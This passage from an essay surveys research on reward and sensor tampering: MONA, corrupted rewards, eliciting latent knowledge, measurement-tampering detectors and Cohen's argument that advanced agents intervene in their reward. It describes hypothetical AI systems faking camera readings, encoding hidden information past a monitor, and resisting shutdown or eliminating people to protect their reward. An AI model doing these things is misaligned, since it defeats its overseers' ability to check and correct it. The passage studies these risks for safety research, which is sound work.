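In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task as intended. Pushing a box in front of the camera earned no immediate reward, and the approval gave the agent no reason to do it. The agent learned to push one box into the hole and stop.

They also tried training the agent to look several steps ahead. The further ahead it looked, the more likely it was to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task at all. Even with large errors, though, they found a middle setting at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

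Heath, an independent researcher, took the following figures for a neural-network version from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, and added a small experiment of his own:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

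In the last row, the approval came from models that had learned to predict whether a move would lead to intended behaviour or to tampering. The zero is less reassuring than it looks because that run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The agent had barely learned the task, so it had little chance to learn to tamper.

The independence of the approval also matters. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality. When they based approval on the decision a frozen model made from the summary, the trained model learned to hint at the nationality through the tone of its summaries. Similarly, an overseer who approved moves in Camera Dropbox by checking the final score would again give the agent an incentive to block the camera.

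MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. If a robot can push the laundry out of sight in one move, and the overseer thinks that move is useful, training will reinforce it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make its actions look good to whoever approves them. They expect single-step tricks to be easier to detect if designers keep each step small enough to judge. That may be true of a grid with two boxes, but a very capable AI could do a lot in one step.

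### When protecting the cameras is enough

More cameras make staging harder. A second camera beside the robot hand would have shown the gap between the fingers and the object. In the flat, each new angle leaves fewer places to hide laundry. Once the cameras cover every corner, the robot may find it easier to wash the laundry than to hide it, and would have to falsify the pictures to avoid the work.

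Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost. Suppose that tidying the flat costs the AI 100 units of effort. Working out how to falsify a picture costs 30, and each camera costs another 2. With $n$ cameras, falsifying is cheaper if

$$30+2n<100, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad n<35$$

With 36 cameras, the AI does better by tidying than by attacking the cameras, but only if it has to attack them one by one. If they all send their pictures through the same server, the AI can attack the server for 30, however many cameras there are. A few sensors of different kinds, on separate networks, may therefore protect the flat better than a hundred identical ones.

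A more capable AI changes these figures. If it can work out the method for 5 and apply it to each camera for 0.1, the designers need more than 950 cameras. It may also tidy for less than 100, so the outcome depends on which becomes easier more quickly, tidying or falsifying. For some tasks, falsifying will probably end up easier. A new drug may need years of trials on real patients however clever its inventor is, while forging the results could take an afternoon.

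Cryptography can make the snapshots much harder to falsify. Designers could hide a secret key in a valuable object and have the camera check many times a second that the object still holds the key. To steal the object without changing the picture, a thief would have to extract the key and install a replacement between two frames. The weak point is attaching the key, because someone has to be sure it went into the right object. A key can also only prove that an object is there. Nobody can attach one to a tidy flat or a happy family, which are much closer to what people want an AI to bring about.

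Designers might add a second sensor to report whether anyone has tampered with the first. Arbital objects that a sufficiently capable AI will eventually be able to interfere with that sensor too. Inspections have the same weakness. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes a case where the sensors that record an inspection are also compromised, and no action can repair them. Or an AI might propose an inspection while the person who should approve it sees something completely different.

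Protecting the sensors matters even if the AI doesn't want good pictures. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers people who use a powerful predictive model to search for actions it predicts will lead to good-looking outcomes. If tampering is the easiest way to get such an outcome, the search may select it even though nobody, including the model, was trying to deceive anyone. After each improvement to the sensors, the search can still find any tampering they miss.

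An AI whose goal is good pictures would behave well only while falsifying them was harder than doing the real work. A flaw in the cameras, or an increase in the AI's abilities, could change its behaviour without changing its goal. People would have to keep the sensors secure against the AI's current abilities for as long as it runs.

None of this protection would restrain Wentworth's AI, which never needed to break into a camera. More cameras would help only if the rating process used them during training, so that the AI's target came to include more places and times. The AI would then have more scenes to arrange, but making a few thousand scenes look good is still far easier than making the whole world good, and the AI could still use everything outside those scenes for other purposes.

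## Telling a good outcome from a tampered reading

Suppose every camera, scale and alarm in a vault indicates that a diamond is still there. Either it is, or someone has stolen it and faked the readings. Better sensors make a successful theft less likely, but a theft that succeeds anyway leaves the same readings as no theft. An AI that runs the vault may have information that the sensors don't show. It may have planned the theft, or had to work out where the diamond would go in order to predict what the cameras would show. People who want to know whether the diamond is there could therefore look for more sources of information, or try to get the information from the AI.

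### What false rewards can hide

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied how much an agent can learn from rewards that may be false. Each state $s$ of the world has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the observed reward there is 1 whatever the true reward is. "Corruption" here means any gap between the observed and true rewards, so the term covers both the boat that circled for points and a hijacked sensor.

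If the corruption could take any form, no agent can be sure of doing well. Every possible world with true reward $\dot R(s)$ has a mirror world in which the true reward is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function cancels the reversal. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it earns a true reward of 0.9 per step in one, it earns 0.1 in the other. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with an ideal agent that knows which world it is in. They prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible agent. Avoiding the shower and baking cakes doesn't help the robot, because the cake reward could be the false one.

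Designers usually know more than this. Suppose they can guarantee that at most $q$ states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. An agent that maximises observed reward can still end up in a corrupt state such as the shower. More surprisingly, so can an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise true reward. In the worlds that Everitt and colleagues construct, both lose $1-1/n$ per step in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The second agent fails because nothing it observes distinguishes a corrupt state from a good one.

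The robot learns the value of the shower only while standing in it, where its sensor fails. It would do better if it could ask a person in the kitchen whether robots should stand in showers, or if its designers evaluated the idea carefully in the lab. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. They prove that if at most $q$ places give false reports, an agent can learn the true reward of every state provided that, for each one, it can get a report from a place known to be safe, or reports from more than $2q$ places. The second condition works by majority vote. If at most two places give false reports, five reports include at least three correct ones, while four might split evenly. The average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward then falls to zero over time. Uesato and colleagues later used a similar separation, called decoupled approval, to train agents.

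The vote relies on errors that depend on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on what the report is about. A faulty sensor errs this way, but a rater who falls for a staged view will give the same wrong answer in five different rooms. Everitt and colleagues say that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions. An AI that can reach the sources is also a problem, because it can increase $q$ as the designers add reports.

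If no better sources are available, an agent can limit its losses without finding out which rewards are false. It can pick a state at random from all those whose observed reward is above some threshold, a method called quantilisation. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the earlier assumptions hold, it loses at most about 0.06 per step. That loss may be acceptable for a robot choosing among thousands of harmless ways to be useful, but quantilisation wouldn't tell the diamond's owner whether the diamond was in the vault.

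### Asking the AI

In a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu proposed using the AI itself as the source of information about the outcome. They imagined an AI operating a diamond vault with so many locks and devices that people can't follow the AI's plans. The AI contains a predictor, a network trained to forecast what the cameras will show after any proposed series of actions. People could watch the forecast video and approve only plans that end with the diamond on its stand. But a plan that ends with a thief holding up a picture of the diamond to the cameras produces the same video.

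The predictor may well have to represent the thief and the picture to forecast that video accurately. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called the task of getting such information out of the predictor "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), where "latent" means hidden from the people who ask.

An obvious approach is to train another network, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a forecast. People ask the reporter whether the diamond is in the vault and reward correct answers in cases they fully understand. Two very different reporters would pass this training. An honest reporter translates what the predictor represents about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that.

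| What happens | Video | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and puts a picture in front of the camera | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

They differ only in the last row, and a person who had only the video would mark the wrong answer as correct. The developers could stage some thefts using pictures and label them correctly. That would rule out a reporter that simulates a naive viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who has heard about the picture trick and would still be fooled by some frauds.

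The target in the snapshot case is the verdict of a hypothetical person who looks at a few images, and the human simulator computes something very close to it. A developer who trained a reporter to catch the snapshot AI could therefore end up with a second system that judges the world in the same way.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using the same kind of causal diagrams as the work on reward tampering. They distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest ones, which report what the agent considers most probable given what it has observed. If a football referee relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time, the referee's call is honest but not truthful when the linesman is wrong. In suitable environments, honest and truthful answers coincide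 for a capable enough agent with enough information, so rewarding truthful answers looks like a good way to get honest ones.

But the developers can only reward answers that their evaluator believes are true. The evaluator may be a person or an automated check, so Friedl and colleagues call the human simulator an "evaluation simulator".

They first consider an evaluator that makes mistakes during training which the agent can learn to predict. Every agent that does as well as possible in training is then an evaluation simulator. Suppose 5% of the training cases have a picture in front of the camera, and the evaluator is fooled every time. An honest reporter gets 95% of the available reward, and the simulator gets all of it. The regular errors that worried Yudkowsky therefore favour the simulator, whereas with random errors the true answer is usually still the most likely to be approved.

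Now suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The honest agent and the simulator then earn the same reward in every training situation. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training strategy may produce the simulator if it does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training.

The paper's title suggests more than the theorem shows. If training is indifferent, it isn't surprising that it might pick the wrong agent. The theorem gives no probability for that outcome, and an honest agent may be just as possible. Real training methods could also favour one reporter over the other, for instance because it is simpler. But the formal definition of indifference covers strategies that, for all the developers know, may produce either agent, so a hidden preference for honesty would not give them a guarantee. The result is a good reason to distrust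 a reporter that has passed only tests its developers could mark.

Some of the paper's other assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in reality. One is that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. A very advanced AI might not represent anything that corresponds neatly to "the diamond", and it is unclear what an honest answer would be then. The theorem about predictable mistakes also assumes that the agent's answer affects its reward only through whether it matches the evaluator's opinion, so it does not cover a chatbot that can talk its raters into a different opinion.

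Friedl and colleagues don't offer a solution, but their result applies to training that depends only on what the agent does. They suggest trying interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, as a source of feedback.

### A different cause for the same picture

The Alignment Research Center had already been working on a way to use a predictor's internals without first finding the part that represents the diamond. The predicted camera images normally agree because they all show the same real room, but when someone tampers, they agree because the forger made them match. If the predictor computes its forecast differently in these two cases, a detector could look for the unfamiliar computation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), which shares its name with the method, describes the aim as flagging unusual episodes without understanding all of a model's reasoning or knowing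 in advance what will trigger the problem. Developers could then discard or investigate those episodes.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea with an imaginary assistant, Rob the Robot. Suppose a vault has sensors for how shiny and how hard its contents are. Rob understands how the predictor works in ordinary cases and knows almost nothing else. He follows the predictor's calculation for the shine sensor and then has to guess the hardness reading. If the vault holds a diamond, he recognises the step where the predictor works this out, and guesses that the hardness reading will be high. If a thief has rigged the shine sensor, the predictor reaches the high shine reading through a calculation Rob has never seen, and he has no idea what the hardness sensor will report.

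This avoids having to choose between the two reporters, because nobody has to label the difficult cases. But a calculation might be unfamiliar because the AI has found a new and perfectly good way to protect the diamond, and a detector that flagged every unfamiliar calculation would reject that too.

The proposal also depends on a mathematical conjecture, that different mechanisms always leave a difference that someone can detect with a reasonable amount of computation. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center tests this against an example from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime. It takes a random smaller number $a$, raises it to the power $n$, divides by $n$ and checks whether the remainder is $a$ again:

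$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n$$

With $a=2$, the number 7 passes because $2^7=128$ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, but 15 fails because $2^{15}=32{,}768$ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. Every prime passes, and nearly every other number fails for most choices of $a$. However, a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is $561 = 3\times 11\times 17$. It passes because of a coincidence among its factors. Subtracting one from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide $561-1=560$.

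Someone who knew only the Fermat test could not tell a Carmichael number, such as 561, from a prime. This hardly matters for a random number, since Carmichael numbers are so rare. But if they used a computer to search for a number that passes the test and has some property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search could well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans with good-looking outcomes could pick out sensor tampering, and the predictor might contain nothing that distinguishes such a plan from one that really makes people happy.

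There would then be no efficient way to compute the honest answer, so developers could not train an honest reporter, whatever they rewarded. Interpretability would face the same obstacle. A system could very skillfully take over from people while, in some sense, not knowing that it was doing so.

Primes are not a true counterexample, because better tests catch Carmichael numbers. The Center's author knew of no clear case of two distinct mechanisms that nobody can efficiently tell apart. But the better tests appeared only in the 1970s, and it's easy to imagine a training process that finds the Fermat test and misses the others. The author saw "maybe" a 20% chance that some precise version of the conjecture is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering, which was enough to make the conjecture a research priority.

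If the conjecture fails, hardened sensors remain an option. The author also considers sensors just strong enough that nobody could defeat them by accident. Any part of an AI that produced a successful tampering plan would then have to be aiming at tampering, and that aim might be detectable even if the predictor's forecast showed no sign of tampering. Another hope is to show that any AI capable of such a plan understands the situation well enough to "know" what it is doing. Neither idea has been stated precisely.

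### Real and fake positives

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research tested simpler detection methods on language models in 2023. They built four datasets in which each example has several yes-or-no measurements of one outcome. An example whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if it is bad.

The examples are divided into trusted and untrusted data. In the trusted data, the situations are simple enough that people can rule out tampering, so the measurements are always right. The untrusted data are more complicated and contain some fake positives, but the detector is trained without labels showing which positives are fake. The researchers have those labels and use them only to choose which methods to present, to score those methods, and to train a separate classifier for comparison.

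In the diamond collection, each example is a short piece of Python code in which a "protector" and a "robber" take turns changing a list that represents the vault. Three measurements then record the highest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock. The protector's code has replaced the functions that report the shine and print the contents, so they report a diamond whatever is in the list. The collection has 20,000 untrusted training examples, 10% of which are fake positives, and 5,000 trusted examples.

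| Collection | What the detector must find out | Measurements | Trusted data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Code built only from simple actions |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story reach its profit target? | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | Simple stories from fewer kinds of prompt |
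| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features of a rewritten version | A separate set of conditions |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Between 5 and 10 tests | Programs of four lines or fewer |

The last collection most resembles ordinary work with coding models. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first passes the tests $1+1=2$ and $2+2=4$.

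Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then looked for signs of tampering in its activations, mostly with probes, which are small classifiers trained on those activations:

- **Evidence of tampering:** The probe learns to recognise examples in which the measurements disagree, as they might after a botched attempt. The researchers then apply it to examples in which they all agree.
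- **Dirtiness:** The probe learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones. The bet is that fake positives will look even less like the trusted data than real ones do.
- **Concept erasure:** The researchers remove the direction in the activations that separates all-positive measurements from the rest. They then train a probe on the trusted data, hoping that it will pick up the real outcome instead.

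Another method, exclusion fine-tuning, leaves some of the untrusted data out of one part of training, so the model has fewer chances to connect signs of tampering with a positive result.

The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On the diamond collection, four methods beat simple baselines such as training on the trusted data alone. Roger and colleagues say in one place that these methods came close to a probe trained on the correct answers, and in another that none did. On the stories, the probe for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect, while a probe trained on the correct answers was almost perfect. Some baselines scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rank fakes above real positives. The evidence probe also beat the baselines on text properties.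 On function correctness, no method did better than the simplest baselines.

The results on the stories are the most informative, because the almost perfect comparison probe shows that the model's activations contained the answer and the detectors failed to extract most of it. With the programs, the model may not have worked out the answer. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, it scored only 0.80 at predicting whether all the tests would pass, compared with 0.93 for the corresponding prediction about the diamond. Disagreement between measurements is also weaker evidence of tampering with the programs than with the diamond. If one camera shows a diamond and another shows an empty stand, someone has probably interfered, but a program that passes four tests and fails the fifth may only have a bug.

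Even a good probe for evidence of tampering would have trouble with attempts by outsiders. Suppose a thief attacks the sensors. The readings are genuine if the AI fights the thief off and fake if the thief succeeds. But the attack could leave traces in both cases, so the probe may not tell the two cases apart.

The approach also needs outcomes that several instruments can measure soon after the AI acts. A power station is a good candidate because people can check whether its electricity is generated there or secretly bought from elsewhere. Roger and colleagues admit that AI alignment research might be a bad candidate, since people may not recognise good work until the whole problem is solved. A detector could then confirm that nobody had tampered with the measurements, but they would still show little about the quality of the research.

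The four collections are fixed, and no AI was trying to get past the detector. Roger and colleagues recommended next testing a detector against an AI that is. Uesato and colleagues trained an agent against a tampering detector, and it learned to move its blocks a little at a time, which suggests that such a test would be much harder.

### Alice and Bob

Later experiments tested the mechanism-based idea on "quirky" language models. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, trained these models to answer as accurately as they could when a question began with the name Alice, and to use a shortcut that was only sometimes right when it began with Bob. A detector then had to use the models' activations to tell the two kinds of answer apart, without any labelled examples of Bob's answers. A simple method scored 0.95 on average, on the same scale as before, and nearly 0.99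 where the models had learned the difference well.

EleutherAI got this result with Mistral 7B. When it trained Llama 3.1 8B in the same way, detection was much worse on tasks other than arithmetic, which EleutherAI called discouraging. Llama had learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob, though somewhat less strongly, and its training error was lower on average. But its activations for the two names were closer together, and the distance between them explained much of the detector's success. A model can evidently follow two different rules without its activations differing enough for a simple detector to work.

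Johnston et al. (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors and found some that did very well on particular tasks, but none that worked for every model and task. They thought such detectors might be useful where a missed case does little harm, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. Bob's shortcut is also easier to detect than a forged picture of a diamond, because nobody designed the shortcut to look like Alice's answer.

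## How the three cases differ, and why the same training could lead to any of them

A detector that looks for forged pictures would find nothing wrong in the restraint case, where the cameras work and the raters may know exactly what has happened. The cases also differ in what the AI needs from people and from the rest of the world:

| | Database case | Restraint case | Snapshot case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
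| Link it seizes | The stored record | The button press | What the camera sees |
| What it must control | The rating software and its storage | The raters' bodies, and anyone who might free them | Whatever is in view at certain places and times |
| Does it need real raters? | No | Yes | No |
| What happens to the raters | Perhaps nothing, if they leave the database alone | They stay in the suits | They have no protection unless they belong in a picture |
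| What happens to the rest of the world | Anything from nothing to databases everywhere | The AI uses whatever helps to keep the suits working | The AI uses it to improve the pictures |
| Would people notice? | Yes, if someone compares the entries with the presses | At once, but too late to stop it | Not from the pictures, though anyone left outside the frame would |

The attacks also require different amounts of power. A fairly weak AI with a stolen password could forge records, but an AI would have to hold off the police to keep a building full of raters in suits. An AI whose target was the raters' button presses might therefore seem harmless while it was weak, since its only way to get more presses would be to please the raters, whether honestly or not. Its developers might see no attack on the rating software before it was strong enough to build the suits.

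### Wentworth's two steps

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth assumes that the AI thinks in terms of internal concepts, some of them close to human ones. It might have one concept of a tidy flat and another of the process that rates the flat. He expects an AI to form a roughly human concept of happiness even without labelled examples. But an AI can have a concept without pursuing it, and he thinks training on ratings determines which ones it pursues.

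In the first step, training makes the AI plan for its concept of the rating process. Suppose a household robot goes through 1,000 training episodes, and in 20 of them the raters make a predictable mistake, such as marking down a flat because the robot rightly moved medicines to a high shelf. A robot that always does what is best for the flat gets 980 thumbs-up, while one that works out what the raters will like gets all 1,000. This small difference always favours the second robot.

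The second step comes after training, when the AI has new options. Its concept of the rating process now covers situations unrelated to tidy flats. For example, the AI may still count a rater in a mechanical suit as a source of thumbs-up, even if the flat is on fire.

Tyre wondered whether this was the distinction between outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is about whether the feedback rewards what the designers want, and inner alignment is about whether the trained AI pursues that. Wentworth called his own distinction "a completely different factorization" because both halves of it are inside the AI. The AI may have the concept of a tidy flat and still plan for something else.

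### Misspecified reward or misgeneralised goal?

"Reward misspecification" usually means that the fault lies entirely in the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, assumes that the agent optimises a proxy reward, so any conflict with the designers' wishes must come from the difference between the proxy and their true preferences.

Goal misgeneralisation is when a model learns the wrong goal even though its training rewards were correct. A host of the podcast Hear This Idea gives an example in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, describing a video game in which the agent has to reach a star. During training the star is always on the right of the screen, so the agent may learn to go right. If it does, it will walk away from a star on the left, even though training rewarded it only for reaching the star.

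The first step in Wentworth's story depends on raters who sometimes reward the wrong behaviour, and the second depends on how a concept extends to new situations. This is why he answered that the story "isn't quite" misspecification.

Suppose the developers had left the training algorithm running after they deployed the AI. Forged database entries and forced button presses would both have counted as high reward. A critic could reasonably say that the developers had been rewarding stored thumbs-up all along, and had never trained an AI that could get them in these ways. For these two outcomes, the disagreement over the label is mostly about words.

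In the snapshot case, by contrast, the real raters might be dead or pressing thumbs-down, so the training algorithm would record little or no reward. The AI would still continue, because its target is the verdict of a hypothetical viewer. Similarly, an AI that built databases all over the universe would get no reward from the extra ones, since the training algorithm reads only the original. The developers' process would not reward either outcome, so a fault in that process can't fully explain them.

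The two labels also suggest different remedies. If the whole problem were misspecification, perfect raters would solve it. Tyre asked about this, and Wentworth agreed that with omniscient raters the problem would potentially go away, "roughly speaking". The robot that cares about the flat would then get 1,000 thumbs-up as well, so training would stop favouring the robot that cares about ratings and would favour neither. If Wentworth's two targets, "happy humans" and "ratings indicating happy humans", always go together in training, something else has to determine which one the AI pursues, such as which is simpler for it to represent. Developers who thought only about misspecification might put all their effort into better raters and still get an AI that pursues ratings.

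Michael Cohen, who was a doctoral student at Oxford when he gave the Hear This Idea interview, has a related objection to the term "specification gaming". He thinks that stories like that of the boat that circled for points lead people to believe more careful designers could have avoided the problem. But a reward must always reach the agent through some physical device, and the agent may be able to interfere with that device no matter how well the designers chose the reward.

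### Four targets that ordinary training can't separate

Suppose the robot trains in a room with nowhere to hide mess from the camera. The raters make no mistakes, the button works, and the database stores every press correctly. The robot's target could be a tidy room, a good-looking picture, a pressed thumbs-up button or a stored thumbs-up. Since it can't reach the camera, the button or the database, it can achieve any of these only by tidying. All four targets therefore lead to the same behaviour and the same reward in every episode.

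An engineer could separate them by introducing faults that give the robot a good result for free. Assume that the robot knows about each fault and saves its effort when tidying would gain it nothing:

| Fault | Tidy room | Good-looking picture | Pressed button | Stored thumbs-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A photograph of a tidy room covers the lens | Tidies | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| The thumbs-up button jams in the pressed position | Tidies | Tidies | Stops | Stops |
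| The database stores every verdict as a thumbs-up | Tidies | Tidies | Tidies | Stops |

The robot keeps tidying only if the fault comes after the robot's target in the measurement channel. Each of the four targets produces a different pattern across the three faults, so the three faults are enough to tell the targets apart.

Faults that withhold a good rating also help show what a robot wants. If someone leaves a cap on the lens and the picture turns black, a robot that only wants a tidy room has no reason to remove the cap, while the other three do. Removing it would restore the picture and probably please the designers, but it would also show that the robot wants more than a tidy room.

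A finer test can show that what looked like one target is two. If the camera starts sending yesterday's picture, a robot that wants the camera to deliver a good picture can stop working, but one that wants the room to look good from the camera's position has to keep tidying. Only the second target fits Wentworth's snapshot case, where the camera is hypothetical.

Tyre had hoped that enough data might determine an AI's goal. He imagined giving it a trillion examples of happy people, enough to capture every feature of happiness that mattered. He wouldn't mind if the AI preferred people who ran as computer emulations, but he would be horrified if it filled the world with imitations of people that acted as if they were having fun but felt nothing. A large and varied set of examples could well rule out many wrong concepts. But a trillion episodes with a working camera, button and database would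 be consistent with all four of the robot's possible targets, because no episode would distinguish between them.

The mistakes in the 1,000 episodes don't help to choose between the three ratings targets either. A robot gets 1,000 thumbs-up whether it pursues good pictures, pressed buttons or stored thumbs-up. Training can therefore lead the AI to prefer ratings to tidy flats without favouring any one of Wentworth's three cases.

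According to *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), Krakovna and Kramar used the term "training-compatible set" in 2023 for goals that fit an agent's training. They argued mathematically, not from an experiment, that an agent that learns a goal from this set is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. If the argument applies here, it also covers the robot that wants a tidy room, since a robot that has been switched off can't tidy. Knowing that an AI had the right one of the four targets would not by itself show that people could switch it off.

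Developers could include broken equipment in training, but they would have to decide what to reward. If the stored record still determines the reward, a jammed button gives the robot a thumbs-up for doing nothing, so training favours a target near the end of the measurement channel. The developers could instead inspect the room and overrule the record, but their inspection would then become part of the channel, and the robot might come to target a good inspection report.

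### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's magic box

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would run such tests itself. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The number is always right, so a badly chosen reward cannot explain what follows. A camera films the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

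The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. Let $b_t$ be the number on the box at time $t$ and $c_t$ the number the camera sees. Two world models, or theories of how actions lead to reward, both fit everything that has happened so far:

$$\text{distal: } r_t=b_t \qquad\qquad \text{proximal: } r_t=c_t$$

"Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means close to it. Under the distal model, the agent gets reward by improving the world, while under the proximal model it needs only a high number in front of the camera. The two models have always predicted the same reward because nothing has ever come between the camera and the box.

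In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter describe how the agent could find out which model is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the camera and the box. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 1, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts a reward of 1. The agent receives 1, so it discards the distal model and from then on tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

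Whether the test is worth making depends on what the agent expects to gain. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to the proximal model, $r$ the reward it gets per step by honest work, $N$ the number of steps it has left and $c$ the cost of the test. If a fake number would earn it the full reward of 1 from then on, the test pays when

$$q\,(1-r)\,N > c$$

An agent that earns 0.6 per step and has 10,000 steps left can expect to gain 40 in reward from testing the proximal model, even if it thinks the model has only a 1% chance of being correct. It should run the test if doing so means giving up less than 40 steps of full reward. With five steps left and odds of a billion to one against the proximal model, it shouldn't run the test.

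The danger comes from what the agent does after tampering. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person over its camera and might then eliminate anyone who could take the photograph down. The agent would never be completely safe from interference. Cohen told Hear This Idea that it would raise its chance of keeping the maximum reward for a million years from 99.9999% to 99.99999% if it could. An asteroid might hit the camera, for example, so the agent has a use for more energy and defences, even when people need the same energy to grow food.

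The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen went through in the interview. He also named ways in which several of them could fail:

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | How it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| It forms theories about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would | A narrow task may not require any such theory |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of a test | Cohen has designed an agent that does not |
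| It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible from the start | For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is much the simpler theory |
| Testing costs it little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards can't spare the time |
| Some available course of action would give it enough power to secure its reward | Physical isolation might leave it without one |
| It would beat less capable opponents, such as people, wherever winning is possible | People might have equally capable AI systems on their side |

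Cohen doesn't expect using other AI systems as guards to work. He argues that guards that would seize control of their own reward, given the chance, have no reason to stop another agent from doing the same. A stronger agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them if they let it act. Two equally strong agents could also cooperate, since the same defence against comets would protect both rewards. The argument assumes that the guards want to control their reward, and a guard with some other goal might refuse the offer.

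The third assumption seems the easiest for designers to influence. One of the podcast's hosts suggested putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that if people used a button to mark such rewards as wrong, the proximal model would only need to add the condition that reward equals the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button, while the distal model would stay the same. He thought that enough such measures might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considered it, and he wanted people to investigate this.

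*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) presents an earlier design by Cohen and co-authors that deliberately uses a bias towards simple models. The agent and its human operator work in a closed room, and the design penalises world models that need more memory. Tracking events outside the room as well as inside takes more memory than tracking the room alone, so with a large enough penalty the agent should reject models that give it a reason to influence the outside world. Cohen acknowledged in the interview that the agent might still manipulate the operator to get better ratings. He considered this bad but far from catastrophic, because the agent would have no interest in what happened after the operator left.

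The hosts also asked why the agent would bother with the whole world if it could change the reward stored in its own memory. Cohen answered that it might do that too, but people would notice and could shut it down the next day. To keep the reward at its maximum, it would still have to stop them.

Cohen's argument makes the three cases less distinct than in Wentworth's account. If an agent can test each link of the channel, it should keep discarding theories about its reward until it reaches the last link that affects that reward. For the household robot, that link would be the stored record or something even closer to the robot. Such an agent might still put raters in suits as a temporary measure, but controlling their fingers would not be a lasting goal.

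Wentworth's AI can't follow this path if it no longer receives reward. It has to act on whichever concept it had when training ended, and none of its tests would produce a reward that contradicted it. Cohen thinks an agent will be less capable if it becomes certain of one theory when several fit its past experience, and that agents which see no reward after training will be of limited use in some settings. His argument is therefore strongest for systems that keep learning what people want while they work.

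Cohen's follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, assigns probabilities to the assumptions and aims to show that the chance of such a catastrophe is above 35%. Six independent, equally likely assumptions would each need a probability of about 84% to give that figure, so modest doubts about each would lower the overall chance quickly.

A commenter on the essay objected that an agent might think of the test but choose not to run it. A monk may suspect that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and refuse to try them because he knows they would change what he wants. In the interview, Cohen answered a similar objection by saying that an advanced agent will often have to learn its goal as it goes. If it faces a series of unfamiliar video games, for example, it has to learn what counts as success from some observation, and it can then interfere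 with that observation.

Each point seems right about a different kind of agent. An agent that treats reward as evidence of what it should be doing has a reason to find out where the reward comes from. The monk and Wentworth's AI lack that reason because each already has a fixed goal. If the AI's goal is to have the raters' fingers on the button, it could discover that the database is much easier to fill and still go on building suits.

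## Whether training on ratings produces an AI that pursues ratings

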